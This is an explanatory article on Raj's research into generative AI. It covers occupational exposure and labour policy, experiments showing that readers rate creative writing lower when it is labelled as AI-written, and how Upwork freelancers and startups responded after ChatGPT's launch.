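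*Generative AI Requires Broad Labor Policy Considerations* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2024) reports that exposure to generative AI, including image generation, is higher in occupations with better pay, more education and more use of creative abilities. It is also higher in occupations with larger shares of women, White workers and Asian workers, and lower in those with larger shares of Black and Hispanic workers. The exposure scores do not show whether these patterns will help or hurt any of the groups. That depends on when AI replaces people and when it assists them, which the authors call an unanswered question, and their policy proposals follow from this uncertainty.

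They therefore advise against aiming policy at particular occupations or groups, at least at first, even though their own rankings would make that easy. They want government statistical agencies to find out how firms use generative AI and what happens to their workers, for example by adding questions to the Annual Business Survey. Agencies could also work with private companies to get more up-to-date figures.

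Because this research will take years, they recommend broad measures in the meantime. Firms may spend too little on training because trained workers can leave for another employer, so they see a case for public funding for it. They mention South Carolina's tax credits for firms that hire apprentices, and suggest extending apprenticeships from the building trades and manufacturing to jobs that need digital skills. They also recommend removing barriers to changing jobs, such as non-compete agreements and some occupational licences, so that workers can move if AI shrinks one sector and expands another.

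The proposals concern the labour market, and Raj's Wharton School page lists no work on AI safety or on long-run risks from AI.

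## How readers, freelancers and firms respond to AI

Raj has studied how people react when AI starts doing some of the work, which exposure scores cannot show. His studies use experiments on readers and records of what freelancers and firms did.

### The disclosure experiments

Raj began the experiments in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. He saw that the tool could do creative work and was curious how people would react, he says in Dolan's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (2026), an article on the psychology news site PsyPost. With Seamans and Justin Berg, who is now at the University of Michigan, he ran 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants. They published the results in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* as *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026).

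The authors recruited participants through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant read and rated one text. The authors randomly told some participants that AI had written the text and others that a person had. The groups rated the same set of texts, so apart from chance, only the stated author can explain a difference in average ratings. ChatGPT had written the texts in 15 of the experiments, and people had written them in the last. Early experiments asked for ratings of creativity, quality and enjoyment from 1 to 7, while most later ones used a broader measure of appeal.

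The human author was usually "a participant in a prior study", according to the study's *Online Appendix*, so readers were comparing AI with an unknown and probably amateur writer. They might react differently if they learned that a novelist they admire had used AI.

Across the experiments, the AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2 per cent, or about 0.3 points on a rating of 5, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. *The authenticity penalty*, a summary for publishers, reports that the fall was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 experiments and gives its size as 0.24 standard deviations, which is small. If ratings follow a bell curve, then about 57 times in 100 a reader who believes a person wrote the text will rate it higher than a reader who believes AI wrote it, compared with 50 times in 100 if there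 were no penalty.

### Attempts to change the penalty

Most of the experiments tested whether something could make the penalty larger or smaller.

| What the authors tested | Experiments | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the writing | 5 | 13,099 | No consistent change in the penalty |
| Basis of evaluation | 1 | 3,590 | No change |
| Beliefs about AI | 5 | 6,006 | No consistent change |
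| Mixed feelings | 2 | 1,703 | AI label did not increase them |
| Human-AI collaboration | 3 | 3,093 | About the same penalty as for AI alone |

The researchers first suspected that readers would mind AI more when the writing seemed more human. They compared first-person with third-person writing, poems with prose, and emotional with neutral pieces, and they also varied the characters. In one experiment, the penalty on creativity and enjoyment was smaller for stories about aliens than for stories about people, as predicted. That difference disappeared when they repeated the test with new stories and 3,510 participants. In the repeat, stories about animals had a larger penalty than stories about people on two of the three ratings, the opposite of the prediction.

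They asked some participants to judge a story's artistry and others its objective quality and coherence. Earlier research had found that people object less to algorithms in practical matters than in matters of pleasure, but the penalty was similar in both groups. Both groups were reading stories, so the result does not show how people would judge an AI-written instruction manual.

Beliefs about AI made no reliable difference either. Reading an article about AI's impressive emotional or cognitive abilities beforehand did not reduce the penalty. In other experiments, the authors tried to make the AI seem human by giving it a name, a gender and a picture. The penalty grew the first time they did this, but not in two repeats with about 900 people each.

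They also considered whether the label left readers with mixed feelings, such as admiration and unease together. Participants rated the text's positive qualities (P) and negative qualities (N) separately on a four-point scale, and the authors calculated:

Ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

Someone who gives two ratings of 3 scores 3, while someone who gives a 4 and a 1 scores −0.5. The AI label lowered the text's appeal but did not raise this score in either experiment.

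In one of the last group of experiments, average appeal was 5.76 when participants believed a person had written the story, 5.44 when they believed AI had, and 5.32 when they believed a person had used AI. The authors repeated the test with five prize-winning stories by human writers, and the averages were 4.94, 4.58 and 4.64, respectively. The difference between AI alone and collaboration was not statistically significant in either test. Admitting to using AI may therefore reduce a story's appeal about as much as giving AI all the credit. But the label did not specify how much the AI had contributed, and readers may have assumed it did most of the work. They might be more forgiving of a writer who used it only to check grammar.

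The choice of story affected scores far more than the AI label did. The best-liked prize-winning story scored about 2.6 points higher than the least-liked, while the label lowered scores by about 0.4 points.

Nine of the 16 experiments began with a prediction about what would change the penalty or whether readers would have mixed feelings. Only two of these predictions received significant support, and neither result replicated. "We really tried at different points to 'break' it," Raj told Dolan, adding that the effect's persistence surprised the authors.

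### Perceived authenticity

In eight experiments, the authors also asked readers how authentic the text seemed. The AI label lowered authenticity ratings, and people who found a text less authentic also liked it less. When the authors compared readers who gave similar authenticity ratings, the penalty nearly disappeared. *The authenticity penalty* reports a total penalty of 0.327 in this analysis, of which 0.292 is linked to authenticity. The remaining 0.034 is too small to distinguish from zero.

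The evidence that authenticity explains the penalty is weaker than the evidence for the penalty itself, because the researchers assigned the label at random but only measured authenticity. A reader who dislikes a story because of its label may also rate it as less authentic. In some experiments, other measures also accounted for the penalty. In one with 856 people, the penalty also disappeared when comparing readers who liked the stated author equally. Two experiments did provide evidence against a rival explanation, that readers feel AI threatens their identity.

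The authors favour authenticity as the "most elegant explanation" because it worked most consistently, but in one of the eight experiments it reduced the penalty on creativity without removing it. A stronger test would change authenticity directly, for example by telling some readers that an AI-written story was based on a real person's diary.

### What changed after the 2023 preprint

The first results suggested a much narrower effect. *Art-ificial Intelligence*, a March 2023 preprint by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reported two experiments. In one, 1,383 people read short stories, some factual and some fictional, about the moon landing, Amelia Earhart's disappearance or the *Mona Lisa*. The AI label had no meaningful effect on their ratings. In the other, 1,342 people read poems about impermanence, regret or memory, and the label lowered all three ratings. Enjoyment fell more for poems in the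 first person.

Raj and colleagues concluded that people might object to AI mainly when it imitates human experience, and saw "general openness" to AI content otherwise. They also found signs that people who knew AI tools well penalised first-person poems less, and suggested that the penalty might fade as people become familiar with the tools.

In a later experiment, 2,753 people read prose stories that were identical except for being written in first or third person. The AI label lowered all three ratings, and the perspective made no significant difference. Familiarity with AI tools did not consistently reduce the penalty across the larger series of experiments. The published paper therefore describes a general penalty on creative writing.

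The poetry experiment became the first of the 16 published experiments, but the short-story experiment is not among them. It is almost certainly the pilot described in the *Online Appendix*, which the authors left out of their combined analysis because it included non-fiction. They report similar overall results with the pilot included, as expected, since about 1,400 people can hardly shift an average based on 27,491.

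The missing result still matters for how widely the penalty applies. The pilot found no penalty on its fictional stories either, and a penalty of the average size would very probably have shown up in a sample that large. Readers may have cared less about the author when the subject was a familiar piece of history, or the novelty of ChatGPT may have offset their dislike. The later experiments do not show which explanation is right.

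### Limits of the experiments

The participants were all in the United States and took part through online sites, whose users, Dolan notes, tend to be fairly comfortable with technology. The poetry experiment's sample resembled the US population in age, race and gender, with an average age of 45. The average age in each of the other 15 experiments was between 32 and 37. All the experiments used writing, so the penalty could be larger or smaller for music or painting.

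The data run from March 2023 to June 2024, about 15 months, although Raj described the period to Dolan as roughly two years. AI writing has since improved and become much more common. The experiments show that the penalty lasted through ChatGPT's early period, but not whether it is still as large.

They also did not test whether AI writes well. Raj told Dolan that the study "does not speak to the quality of AI-generated creative goods at all", because the authors kept the text the same and changed only the label. Next, he wants to study how AI changes the character of creative work. By January 2026, Raj was working with Berg and Shun Yiu on a project about using generative AI in creative tasks.

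Finally, readers give up nothing when they rate a text. In one experiment with 864 participants, people could give up a 10-cent bonus to read another text, and the AI label did not affect how many did so. This is only weak evidence that the label lowers readers' opinions without changing their choices, because in this experiment it did not significantly lower the text's appeal, except when the AI was made to seem human.

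### Freelancers on Upwork

*Strategic Responses to Technological Change*, a 2024 working paper by Yiu, Seamans, Raj and Ted Liu, studies Upwork, an online labour platform where freelancers bid for jobs that clients post. An early version used about 6.6 million monthly records on 312,143 freelancers, according to Knowledge at Wharton. It focused on people who had been active on the site for at least three months before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

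These freelancers made 51 to 62 per cent fewer bids after the launch, and the drop lasted for nearly a year. Total earnings and contracts on the platform stayed steady. According to slides from October 2024, the analysis used the previous year as a comparison. In an invented example, a freelancer makes 20 bids a month before the launch and 8 afterwards, a fall of 12. If similar freelancers cut their bids by 2 over the same months a year earlier, the estimated effect is a fall of 10.

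This comparison accounts for seasonal changes and the usual rate at which freelancers leave the site. Its weakest assumption is that bidding would have changed in the same way in both years without ChatGPT. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and many technology firms laid off staff, so clients and freelancers might have behaved differently anyway.

Freelancers' responses depended on their market. In copywriting and translation, where demand fell, freelancers were more likely to move into new kinds of work, and some left the platform. In software development and data analysis, the main change was an influx of competitors, many from abroad. Established freelancers there tended to stay in their field but aimed a smaller share of their bids at jobs worth over $1,000. More experienced and skilled freelancers changed their mix of work less and were more likely to adopt AI within their existing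 fields.

In January 2026 the paper was still under revision for *Organization Science*, which has since published it under a new title, *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change*. The published version compares freelancers whose skills were more or less exposed to AI, before and after the launch. More exposed freelancers moved away from their previous fields and towards higher-value contracts. Highly skilled freelancers were less likely to cut back, change fields or move upmarket, which the authors attribute to their having more to lose by leaving a specialism.

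Comparing freelancers who are more and less exposed to AI over the same period accounts for economic shocks that affected everyone equally. However, it relies on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel, and the paper's own findings give reason to doubt this. If translators leave for less exposed work, they increase competition for freelancers in the comparison group.

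The shift towards higher-value contracts also seems to conflict with the earlier version, in which freelancers facing more competition turned to lower-value jobs. Both findings could be true, because the two versions compare different groups. For now, the evidence that freelancers changed what they bid for is stronger than the evidence on whether they bid for higher- or lower-value jobs.

Raj told Knowledge at Wharton that "the key story here isn't that jobs disappeared overnight." Another study in the same journal was bleaker. INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* reports that freelancers lost jobs and income after generative AI arrived, with the largest losses among top performers. These losses could be consistent with the steady totals on Upwork if newcomers took work from established freelancers. Raj thinks AI is helping less skilled workers compete with more skilled ones,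 and that governments should help people move to other work. He does not yet see an existential threat to freelancing, but expects more disruption if AI becomes more autonomous.

### Chatbots in startups and hiring for AI skills

Raj has two working papers on how firms respond to AI. "ChatBot Adoption and Startup Employment", with Michael Impink, examines employment at high-tech startups that adopt chatbots. "Follow the Leader?", with Seamans, examines when employers invest in workers with AI skills because their peers have done so. As of January 2026, *Management Science* had asked for a revision of the first paper and was reviewing the second.

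Startups choose whether to adopt a chatbot, just as delivery companies chose which cities to enter. A startup with a surge of customers may install a chatbot and hire staff in the same month, while one short of money may install a chatbot and cut staff.

It is hard to tell whether firms copy each other's hiring or respond to the same cause. Two banks in the same city may both advertise for machine-learning engineers because a new tool has become useful to banks, even if neither has noticed the other. Knowing which bank advertised first helps only a little, because the larger bank may react faster to the same news. Evidence of imitation would be stronger if a bank hired more after a rival had increased its hiring for a reason that applied only to the rival, such as an order from its foreign parent company.

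### Experiments and records compared

The label almost certainly caused the lower ratings in the disclosure experiments, but the setting was artificial. Participants learned about the author from a single sentence, whereas someone choosing a book also sees its price, cover and reviews, and may never find out whether the writer used AI.

The Upwork records cover real decisions that many thousands of freelancers made about their work over a period of months. But ChatGPT became available to everyone at about the same time, so there was no unaffected group to show what would have happened without it. The researchers had to construct a comparison, and the results depend partly on which one they chose.

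Martin Abel of Bowdoin College gave 654 people a short story labelled as written by either a human or AI, and measured how much real money they would pay and how much work they would do to finish reading it. People rated the story lower when it had the AI label, as Raj and his coauthors had also found. But the label did not change how long people spent reading or how much they would pay or work to reach the end, even among the 36 per cent who said they valued human writing more.
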